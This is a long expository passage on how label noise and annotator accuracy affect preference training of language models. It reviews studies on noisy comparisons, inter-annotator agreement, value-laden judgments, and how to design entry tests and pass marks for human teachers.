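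Whether wrong or missing labels did more harm depended on the learning algorithm. Naive Bayes, which in this version summarises each class by its average features, coped better with wrong labels than with missing ones. Missing labels did less harm than wrong ones to support vector machines, which draw boundaries between classes, and to the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new item by a vote among the three most similar labelled examples. A vote among only three examples still goes wrong fairly often when many labels are wrong, while an average over all the stored examples of a class is much less sensitive to a few wrong ones.

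Performance fell most steeply when a support vector machine chose its own questions. It requested labels for items close to its decision boundaries, where its predictions were least certain. Wrong labels shifted those boundaries, which led the learner to request labels for less useful items. Much of the theory misses this effect because it treats the choice of questions and the teacher's errors as separate problems.

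These results do not show which of the two faults is generally worse. Tegen and colleagues spread the wrong labels evenly over the incorrect classes, which makes them easier to average out. They also penalised silence heavily, because a learner that missed a label had to wait 200 items for another. In some runs the user supplied labels only when the model made a mistake, and the researchers assumed that even an unreliable user would notice every mistake. Still, the experiments show that a strict accuracy threshold can do more harm than good when labels are scarce and the learner is good at averaging out wrong ones.

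### Language models trained on noisy comparisons

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how the noise rate affects preference training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Their model had 770 million parameters, small even by 2024 standards, and learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to reply helpfully in conversation.

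As the standard of correctness, the researchers used a larger model with 11 billion parameters, trained to score answers. For each prompt, the small model wrote eight answers, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A simulated teacher compared the answers in each pair and contradicted the large model's scores at a chosen rate between 5% and 50%. After training, the large model compared new answers from the small model with answers from the version before preference training. A win rate of 50% means that preference training made no difference.

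More noise always lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version, and the decline became steeper as noise increased. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% when 45% of the comparisons were wrong, but it fell below 50% when half were wrong, so training on random choices left the model slightly worse than no preference training.

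The squared rule probably explains the steepening. By that rule, 100,000 comparisons with 10% errors are worth about 64,000 perfect ones. With 30% errors they are worth 16,000, with 40% errors 4,000 and with 45% errors only 1,000. Models usually gain less from additional data the more they already have, so a reduction from 64,000 to 16,000 may hardly affect the win rate, while a reduction from 4,000 to 1,000 lowers it noticeably.

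Real preference data lies close to the steep part of this curve. Gao and colleagues, the source of the 20% to 40% estimate quoted earlier, cite a range of 19% to 37% for human teachers, based on crowdworkers' judgments on a benchmark of chatbot answers. A developer at the lower end of that range has little to gain from small improvements in accuracy, but at the upper end, a further drop of a few points could remove much of the benefit of preference training.

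Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of mistake. One simulated teacher reversed its choices at random, another erred more often when the two answers had similar scores, and a third judged each answer by a score with random error added. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage, and the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters more than their type. This conclusion probably holds only for fairly mild errors. None of the three teachers systematically preferred the worse answer on a whole class of questions, as people with a shared misconception do. The teachers also become hard to tell apart at high noise rates, because a teacher that errs mainly on close calls can reach an overall error rate of 45% only by choosing almost at random on clear cases too.

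### A flatter curve

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary preference training loses much less. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, with up to 40% of the choices reversed at random. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the first model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. In a separate experiment, they trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits and tested how often it gave the larger digit a higher score. The table shows the results of ordinary training, without any special protection against noise.

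| Choices reversed | Anthropic HH: wins | UltraFeedback: wins | Digits: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% | 89.8% |
| 10% | – | – | 80.8% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% | 66.2% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% | 58.3% |

With 40% of choices reversed, the language model lost only about five points on either dataset, while the digit network lost more than thirty. The Anthropic data already contained crowdworkers' mistakes before the researchers reversed any choices. If 25% of the original choices were wrong, for example, reversing 40% of all choices would raise the noise rate to 45%. On the curve that Gao and colleagues found, such an increase would cause a large loss, so the language model's small loss needs explaining.

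Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies measured success. Gao and colleagues compared each trained model with its own starting version, so a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. Nishimori and colleagues compared theirs with reference answers, and a capable model can beat many of those before any preference training. If the model already won 78% of the time on the Anthropic prompts, preference training would have added 6.5 points with the original choices and only 1.6 points with 40% of them reversed. A fall that looks small in the table could therefore mean that most of the benefit had gone.

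The effect of label errors also depends on the judge. In the earlier experiment, the model that defined the correct choices also judged the final answers, so every wrong choice moved the small model away from the answers the judge preferred. Nishimori and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It did not label the training pairs in either dataset, and its standard of helpfulness may differ from the one behind the labels. If so, making the labels more or less accurate would affect its judgements less.

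The amount of data cannot explain the difference. Gao and colleagues drew on training sets of about 93,000 and 160,000 entries, and their four pairs per prompt gave the model far more comparisons than the 20,000 that Nishimori and colleagues used. More data should have made Gao and colleagues' curve flatter, but it was the steeper of the two. The models also differed. Nishimori and colleagues started from a larger and newer model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so it had less to learn from the comparisons, and errors in them may have harmed it less.

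The digit network shows what happens when a learner has no such head start and fits its training data too closely. Its results are almost exactly what one would expect if the teacher's errors passed straight into the network. A network that is right 89.8% of the time with clean labels would then be right

89.8% × (1 − η) + 10.2% × η

of the time at a noise rate of η. This gives 73.9% for a noise rate of 20% and 58.0% for 40%, compared with the measured 73.9% and 58.3%. The errors evidently did not cancel, as they had for Rolnick and colleagues on the same kind of digits. The network went through its 10,000 pairs a hundred times, which probably gave it the chance to memorise individual wrong answers. The language model saw each comparison once.

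Training methods designed for noisy labels recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 30% of choices reversed, one such method ranked 82.2% of the digit pairs correctly, so the labels still contained a lot of information that ordinary training had not used. Wang and colleagues also report that their corrected training outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. They object that one of those earlier corrections is impractical because the developer must know the noise rate precisely. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the exact rate, and at 40% noise it still did no better than ordinary training, with win rates of 79.7% and 55.2%. A developer who knows how often teachers are wrong may therefore still be unable to correct for their errors.

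### Errors that resemble human ones

Randomly reversed choices approximate slips of attention reasonably well, and they also cover one common bias, a teacher's leaning towards the answer on the left of the screen. Suppose the better answer is on the left in 80% of pairs, and the teacher always chooses it there. When the better answer is on the right, the teacher wrongly picks the left one half the time, so 10% of all choices are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on these choices faces the same problem as one trained on choices with 10% random errors. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot learn a preference for the left.

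The proof requires that errors do not depend on the content of the answers. A teacher who favours long answers violates this requirement, because they will favour the same answer wherever it appears, and the reward model can learn to score length. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also differ from real data because people are more likely to mislabel answers that resemble each other. Tegen and colleagues make the same point about items near the border between two classes.

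Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, approximated human error more closely by using small language models and people working under time limits as teachers. These teachers supplied both the example answers and the comparisons for training a more capable model. Because their mistakes came from limited ability or limited time, the mistakes were likely to cluster on the harder questions.

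Training on the unreliable example answers still improved the model somewhat, but the DPO preference training that followed did not improve it further. In both of the curves above, by contrast, ordinary preference training kept some of its value at error rates of 40%. A developer who relies on experiments with random errors could therefore overestimate what preference training will achieve with struggling teachers.

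The researchers also used the same unreliable comparisons to correct the example answers. The teacher compared each original answer with an alternative that a model had written, and the alternative replaced the original if the teacher preferred it. The researchers then retrained the model on the revised set, which worked better than DPO on mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following. This is likely because a wrong comparison did limited damage when it only replaced one plausible example with another, whereas in DPO it directly pushes the model away from the better answer.

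### Choosing a threshold from a slope

None of these experiments found an accuracy above which errors are harmless. Performance declines from the first errors onwards, in most cases faster as accuracy approaches chance. A developer therefore has to decide how much performance to give up for cheaper or more plentiful teachers. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 20 to 30 points of win rate, compared with less than ten points for raising it from 80% to 90%. The same effort improves performance more when it goes into keeping out teachers who are close to guessing.

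That curve bends at an accuracy of about 60% to 70%, but a pass mark there would leave no margin. A margin is needed because human errors tend to cluster, unlike random reversals, and because a teacher's measured accuracy is only an estimate. Where a single wrong answer can ruin an attempt, as with the cleaning robot, even 80% may be too low.

The curves also describe the noise rate of a whole dataset, whereas a gate admits or rejects individual teachers. With one teacher, the dataset's noise rate is the same as the teacher's error rate. In a large team, a weak teacher changes the overall rate only slightly, and the developer has to weigh the extra labels against the extra noise. The squared rule gives a rough answer if errors are random and every label counts equally. Under this rule, a dataset's value grows with the number of labels multiplied by the square of the average signal, 2p − 1,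 so adding a few labels from a new teacher raises the value only if that teacher's signal is more than half the team's average.

For a team that is right 80% of the time, the average signal is 0.6, so a new teacher needs a signal above 0.3, or an accuracy above 65%. For a team at 90%, the break-even point rises to 70%. A teacher at 60% is better than chance, but adding their labels to either team's would leave the model with less to learn from. If the developer gives less weight to less accurate teachers, the break-even point falls towards chance, although the extra labels may not be worth paying for.

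## The standard against which a teacher is scored

Whether a teacher reaches a pass mark of 80% can depend on whose answers count as correct. A developer can compare a teacher's answers with ones that experts fixed in advance, with those of its own researchers or other teachers, or with the teacher's own earlier answers. A teacher can do well on any of these comparisons and still be wrong.

### Gold items fixed by experts

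A developer can easily write gold items for sums or pixel labels, but it usually has to ask an expert which of two chatbot replies is better. The expert's opinion then serves as the correct answer, and the teacher's score measures agreement with it.

Experts often disagree. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts by having teachers compare pairs of summaries. When the OpenAI researchers who ran the project made the same comparisons, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the pairs.

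Discussion is therefore a good way to settle gold items, although it is slow and people can persuade each other of a wrong answer. A quicker method is to keep only the items on which the experts agreed at once. These tend to be easy, so teachers would score higher on the test than in their ordinary work.

### Agreement with the researchers

Researchers can also answer a sample of the teachers' ordinary questions and compare the answers. OpenAI paid close attention to this comparison after an earlier summarisation project, by Ziegler and colleagues, went wrong. The labellers in that project liked summaries that copied text from the original post, and the model learned to copy. Its summaries met the labellers' standard, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

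Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room, sending them regular feedback and tracking their agreement throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but some of the disagreement probably came from different definitions rather than carelessness. The training worked well by the crowdworkers' own standard, since they preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time.

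A teacher can also score low by disagreeing with one researcher's unusual preferences. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests checking for this by measuring how often researchers agree with each other.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

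κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a teacher and a researcher each sort the same 100 replies into harmful and acceptable. Each marks 10 as harmful, but only 4 replies appear on both lists. They agree on those 4 and on 84 acceptable replies, so their observed agreement is 88%. If each had picked 10 replies at random, they would on average have agreed on 1 harmful reply and 81 acceptable ones, which gives a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore

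(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A teacher who marked every reply acceptable without reading any would agree with the researcher 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. A pass mark of 89% on raw agreement would accept this teacher and reject one who tried to judge the replies but scored below that mark.

When each of two answers is correct half the time and teachers choose them equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one. Under those assumptions, the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues measured corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and Anthropic's 63% corresponds to 0.26.

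### Why researchers' agreement limits the pass mark

When two researchers choose different summaries, one of them must be wrong, assuming that one summary is better. If they disagree on 27 pairs out of 100, at least 27 of their 200 answers are wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%. A perfect teacher scored against each researcher's answers in turn would therefore average no more than 86.5%.

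The calculation can go further if errors are independent. A teacher with accuracy p, scored against a researcher with accuracy q, will agree with the researcher at a rate given by

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The two signals from the earlier arithmetic multiply, so errors in the answer key lower a teacher's score just as the teacher's own errors do. Researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time would each be right about 84% of the time. Against a key written by one of them, a perfect teacher would score 84%, a teacher who is right 90% of the time would score 77%, and another researcher would score 73%.

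A typical researcher would therefore fail if the pass mark on undiscussed comparisons were 80%, and even a perfect teacher would fail if it were 90%. The labellers' 77% is higher than the researchers' agreement with each other, but the researchers' figure has a standard error of 4 points, so the labellers may have been no more accurate than the researchers.

A developer has to make the same conversion when it chooses a pass mark based on the effect on training. For a team that is right 80% of the time, the break-even accuracy for a new teacher was 65%. A teacher with that accuracy would score only about 60% against the team's imperfect answer key. Settling the key by discussion raises the highest score a teacher can get. If 95% agreement reflects real accuracy, a perfect teacher could score up to 97.5%, and a pass mark of 80% becomes reasonable.

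### Agreement among teachers

A developer can give several teachers the same question and compare their answers without an answer key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are close to the researchers' 73% agreement on summaries, although the InstructGPT labellers judged a much broader range of tasks.

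Teachers can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all like copied sentences. Low agreement can also make good teachers hard to identify. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support human agency, had 468 online workers assess 900 replies. An individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the workers' average, at 0.58.

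When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on the task. If so, a threshold based on agreement with other workers could reject someone who knows more than those workers do.

### Agreement with oneself

A developer can put an upper limit on a teacher's accuracy without knowing any correct answers, by showing the teacher the same items twice. If a two-choice question has a right answer, a teacher who answers it both ways must be wrong once. A teacher who changes their answer on 30% of repeated items can therefore be right at most 85% of the time.

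Self-consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. A teacher who always prefers the longer reply will never change an answer but may be wrong more often than right.

Even experts can be very inconsistent on questions of interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, asked an expert to divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert, who had written the labelling scheme, repeated the exercise three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.73, but the labels had kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29.

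A strict threshold for self-consistency would have rejected the expert who wrote the scheme. In two of the myths, however, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later, so the label changes were not just random error. Shvets deliberately provided no answer key, because the text does not settle which function a segment has. One expert cannot show how common such instability is, but a developer who uses a single expert's labels as gold answers should at least check whether the expert would give them again.

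Some teachers cannot take any of these tests. Chatbot services sometimes show users two replies to their own question and ask which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a platform does not choose these questions and cannot make users answer them again, and that having experts check every one would be impractical. They suggest taking the two replies from models of different strength and recording how often each user picks the stronger model's reply:

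P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70%, a half-attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time and a careless one 50%. But a rate of 60% could also come from an attentive user and a smaller difference between the models. Cai and Li therefore propose estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons by engineers or language experts, so the method still depends on expert judgment. It can also rate a user as careless when the weaker model serves that user's needs better.

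### Answers without a stable opinion behind them

All these standards assume that teachers have opinions to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is often false for questions about values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. These answers, called non-attitudes, can change almost at random when someone repeats the question. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a small change of wording can alter it.

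The researchers looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a request was on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because a robustness check on about 44,000 pairs gave 55%. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained identical replies, so some teachers may have been reacting to real differences between the replies.

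The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a PRISM teacher gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One teacher scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and only one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. The researchers based these classifications on their own judgment of what someone could plausibly have an opinion about.

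PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so the researchers compared differently worded requests. On three pairs they judged equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One teacher gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. On four pairs where one request was clearly worse, teachers rated the milder one at least 15 points higher 8% of the time.

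Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much each teacher's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of that teacher's ratings. Teachers in the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Removing the less consistent teachers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If their inconsistency were only random error, removing those teachers should not have moved the average so far in one direction.

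The 18.6% figure may combine two separate comparisons. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five teachers for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. Compared with votes drawn from all teachers, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together that is 28 changes, or 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the percentage was calculated this way, removing the less consistent teachers alone changed only about 11% of verdicts.

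The consistency measure may also favour teachers who judge by topic. A teacher who rates every request about self-harm at 90 will look consistent, while one who usefully distinguishes a prevention question, rated 10, from a dangerous request, rated 100, will look inconsistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" teachers were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent teachers would produce a better reward model.

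Consistency checks cannot detect a teacher who applies the wrong criterion every time. If one teacher takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent.

A developer also could not screen out inconsistent teachers by their background, because age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms teachers. Consistency varied gradually from teacher to teacher, with no separate group of bad ones. The topic accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the teacher did, so rewriting or dropping difficult questions might help more than removing people.

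### Whose judgment the teacher supplies

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right standard depends on why the developer is asking people. Teachers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

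The table gives one of Coyne's examples for each role, counting the two kinds of evidence separately, and the standard that suits it.

| Question | What the teacher supplies | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers' taste, applied to new cases | The designers' own answers |
| Is its advice on the dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Answers that experts have checked |
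| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | The spread of answers in a representative sample |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A decision on the public's behalf | No answer key; a fair and representative procedure |

An accuracy gate fits the first two rows. A teacher who stands in for the designers but often disagrees with them is doing the job badly. The InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment. On factual questions, a teacher can be wrong whatever anyone thinks, but the answer key has to come from people who know the subject, and the designers may not know it.

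In the last two rows, a gate can remove the information the developer wanted. Suppose a fifth of the public finds a certain kind of joke offensive, the designers do not, and such jokes make up 20 of 100 gold items. People who object to the jokes but share the designers' views on everything else score 80%. A pass mark of 85% excludes all of them, so the remaining data contains no objections to the jokes. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, because one part of the process undermines the purpose of another.

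Developers often leave the teacher's role unclear. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's labellers were told to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to follow company policy, their own views or those of the community. Labellers may have chosen different standards, which would lower their agreement even if they all worked carefully.

The public usually cannot tell which role the teachers had. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The developers said little about how they selected and trained their teachers, and often did not make clear who had chosen the models' objectives.

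### Gating facts and sampling values

One objection to accuracy gates is that they impose the designers' views while appearing only to remove errors. A company can say that its model reflects the judgments of thousands of people even if it admitted only teachers who agreed with its staff. Coyne warns that the company may seem to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with these teachers, although it kept nearly all the control.

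Designers can reply that someone has to be answerable for the model, and that using their own standard makes clear that they are. Coyne accepts this as a reason to treat teachers as an extension of the designers on some questions. The argument is more convincing for tone than for politically disputed questions, where a few people at a company would be deciding for millions.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by asking teachers about each criterion separately. For two medical answers, it could ask which states the dose correctly and which has the more suitable tone, instead of asking which is better. Only teachers who pass a test of medical knowledge would answer the first question. A representative sample of people could answer the second. They would not be scored against an answer key, and the developer would keep the share who chose each answer, not just the majority's choice.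 People who know no medicine could still judge tone, and an expert's taste would count no more than anyone else's.

This costs more, because each criterion needs its own teachers, instructions and checks. The developer must also decide how to weight the criteria when they conflict, a question Coyne leaves open. He points out that a single overall judgment already contains a hidden weighting.

Sorting the questions into facts and values requires judgment. Coyne treats the election question as one for the public, even though the result is a fact, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A designer who called it a factual question could apply an accuracy threshold to it and exclude everyone who disputed the answer key. Separating the two therefore limits the designers' influence only if someone else can see and challenge how they sorted the questions.

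Teachers who are sampled for their values still need some screening, since random clicks don't reflect anyone's values. Self-consistency is an obvious test because it needs no answer key. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the teachers was also considerably stricter, so filtering on consistency would have changed whose values the model learned. A developer who uses this filter should compare the results with and without the excluded teachers before treating their answers as noise.

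## The entry test and its pass mark

A ten-question entry test with a pass mark of 8 admits 93% of the teachers who are right 90% of the time, but also 38% of those who are right only 70% of the time. A developer can reduce such mistakes by asking more questions, although a longer test costs more. Even a long test will overestimate teachers' accuracy if its questions are easier than those they will answer during training.

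### From candidate to teacher

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry test in unusual detail. The test was for crowd workers recruited to check the contents of SafeTutors, a benchmark that measures whether AI tutors harm students' learning. The workers did not train a model, but a developer could test teachers in the same way.

The researchers tested candidates on ten exchanges between a student and a tutor, drawn from a pool kept out of the benchmark. Each exchange had a label naming a risk to the student, and candidates had to say whether the label was right. For example, a bored student's wish to change the subject is mainly a case of unproductive questioning, so a candidate should reject a label that calls it a motivation problem. The researchers decided the correct answers beforehand and set the pass mark at 8. Of 33 candidates, 24 passed.

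The workers also had to complete training before the real work. They read the guidelines and studied three worked examples for each kind of risk, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then labelled 15 practice items, on which they had to match at least 80% of the settled answers, and discussed their disagreements in a shared document.

A developer can also train the candidates who fail and test them again. This makes sense for someone who misread the instructions, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A teacher who stays at 70% accuracy and takes three different ten-question tests has a 76% chance of passing at least one.

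Repeated testing also uses up gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that when the pool is small, questions repeat and workers flag them. In *SemStyle* (2018), a project on computer-written image captions, the crowdsourcing platform never showed a worker the same gold item twice, so the number of gold items limited how much work each person could do.

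### What a short test lets through

If a teacher has accuracy p and all the questions are equally hard, the chance of getting exactly i of n questions right is

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. A teacher at 70% gets exactly eight of ten right 23% of the time, nine 12% of the time and all ten 3% of the time, which adds up to the 38% chance of passing. The table gives the chance of passing for other teachers and tests.

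| True accuracy | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 74% | 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 38% | 58% |
| 70% | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 1% | almost never |

The test can admit a teacher whose true accuracy is too low (a false pass) or reject one whose true accuracy is high enough (a false fail). Raising the mark from 8 to 9 out of 10 reduces false passes but rejects a quarter of the teachers who are right 90% of the time. Asking 50 questions and keeping the mark at 80% reduces both kinds of mistake. Teachers whose accuracy is close to the mark will still often be wrongly admitted or rejected, however long the test is, but those mistakes matter least.

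Hazra and colleagues give the pass mark as at least 80% in most places, but one line of their appendix gives it as more than 8 out of 10. On such a short test, requiring 9 correct answers instead of 8 would cut from 38% to 15% the chance that a teacher with 70% accuracy wrongly passes.

How many weak teachers get in also depends on who applies. Suppose 100 people take the test, of whom 20 are right 90% of the time and 80 are right 70% of the time. If passing requires 8 correct answers out of 10, about 19 of the stronger group and 31 of the weaker group pass, so most of the admitted teachers are weak. If it requires 40 out of 50, about 20 strong teachers and 6 weak ones pass.

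The share of candidates who pass a short test is weak evidence of how well the test works. If all 33 of the SafeTutors candidates had been right 82% of the time, about 24 would have passed, and the nine rejected workers would have been just as good as the rest. If 24 had been right 90% of the time and nine had been right 60% of the time, about 24 would also have passed, but the test would have removed most of the weak candidates. The practice round helped somewhat. If errors are independent, a worker who is right 70% of the time has only an 11% chance of reaching 80% on both the test and the 15 practice items, while one who is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance.

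### How many questions are enough

The number of questions a developer needs depends on how small a difference in accuracy the test has to detect. Telling a teacher at 90% from one at 70%, with about a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 40 questions. Telling 80% from 75% at the same error rate takes about 750, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions. An entry test can therefore exclude people who are guessing or badly confused, but it cannot rank competent teachers.

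Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), approached the problem from the side of cost. They considered workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker may consistently guess too high or too low, and the researchers use gold items to measure this bias and subtract it. A worker has time for ℓ items, so every gold item takes the place of one whose answer the researchers want to know. With k gold items per worker, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

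(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

Adding gold items lowers the numerator, because the worker's bias is measured better, but it also lowers the denominator, because fewer answers remain for the real questions. The best number of gold items is close to the square root of ℓ. For a worker who answers 100 items, the formula gives 9. Using either 1 or 50 would make the error about two thirds larger. If workers also differ in how much their answers scatter, the best number rises to about 15.

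Researchers need fewer gold items if they also use the workers' answers to the real questions, estimating the true values and each worker's bias together. The best number of gold items per worker is then ℓ, the number of questions the worker answers, divided by the square root of the number of real questions, so a worker who answers 100 out of 10,000 questions needs only one. This reduction depends on having the right statistical model. When Liu and colleagues deliberately used a model that ignored the workers' biases, the combined method needed almost half of each worker's time for gold items and still did worse than scoring on gold items alone.

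They also tried the methods on two sets of real estimates. In one, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household products, and all tended to guess too low. Gold items revealed this shared error, which comparing the students with each other could not have done. In the other, 386 people predicted the results of American football games. The square-root rule predicted the best number of gold items well for the football games and somewhat underestimated it for the prices, though the underestimate hardly affected the final error.

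The SafeTutors workers labelled 150 items each, for which the simplest version of the rule gives 11 gold items, close to the ten they received. The rule does not directly apply to an entry test, because Liu and colleagues keep every worker and correct the answers, while an entry test is used to exclude some workers. The principle still applies that a test should be longer when the teacher will do more work afterwards.

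For example, suppose each answer from the 100 candidates in the earlier example costs 1 dollar, including test answers, and the admitted teachers share the remaining work equally. The last two columns of the table show how many perfect labels their labels are equivalent to, which is the number of labels multiplied by the square of the average signal.

| Entry test | Cost of testing | Average accuracy of admitted teachers | Perfect labels from a $6,000 budget | Perfect labels from a $50,000 budget |
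|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 74% | 1,380 | 11,500 |
| 8 of 10 | $1,000 | 78% | 1,520 | 14,900 |
| 40 of 50 | $5,000 | 85% | 490 | 22,300 |

With the small budget, the long test uses most of the money before training begins, and the short test is slightly better than no test. With the large budget, the long test nearly doubles what the developer gets, even though it takes a tenth of the money. The example assumes that teachers make random errors and that the 26 people who pass the long test are each willing to provide about 1,700 labels.

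*Cheaper and Better* (2015) reports a similar benefit from selecting workers. In a simulation with 31 workers, 1,000 two-choice questions and ten gold items, a method that selected fewer than ten workers got better results than one that hired as many as the budget allowed. The method accounted for the uncertainty in each worker's score, and its choices improved with more gold items. The simulated workers averaged only about 53% accuracy and varied widely, so selection probably helped more than it would with typical paid teachers.

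### Setting the mark

A developer can base the pass mark on the scores of careful people. Researchers or trusted teachers take the test, which uses only items with a clear answer, and the developer sets the mark a little below their scores. If they average 92% on 50 questions, luck will typically move a score by about 4 percentage points in either direction. A pass mark of 42 correct answers, or 84%, would then reject only about 2% of equally careful candidates. It would admit 31% of candidates who are right 80% of the time and 2% of those who are right 70% of the time.

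This method is good at finding people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, since those are the likely reasons for missing many clear cases. But it only compares candidates with the people who took the test first. If the training method needs 95% accuracy and careful people reach 92%, the mark will admit teachers who are not accurate enough, and the developer needs a different task or a more tolerant algorithm.

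The developer can instead start from how much harm wrong answers do. The simulated cleaning robot gained almost nothing from advice that was 80% accurate, while the language model that Gao and colleagues trained already got most of the benefit at 70%. A developer who expects a result like the language model's might choose 70% as the minimum acceptable accuracy.

The pass mark has to be higher than the minimum accuracy, because some people will score above their true accuracy. On a 50-question test with a pass mark of 80%, a teacher who is right 70% of the time has an 8% chance of passing. With 200 questions, a mark of 75% is enough to keep the chance that low. No mark works well with ten questions, because 15% of teachers with 70% accuracy would score at least 9, and requiring all 10 would reject 65% of teachers who are right 90% of the time. A developer who copies another project's pass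 mark should therefore also copy the test length. If the answer key contains errors, the mark should be slightly lower.

The third approach compares teachers by what they cost. Under the squared rule, the amount a model learns per dollar is

(2p − 1)² / price per label.

A teacher who is right 90% of the time and charges 3 dollars a label provides 0.64 / 3, or about 0.21, per dollar. One who is right 70% of the time and charges 1 dollar a label provides 0.16 per dollar. The more accurate teacher is the better buy at any price below 4 dollars a label.

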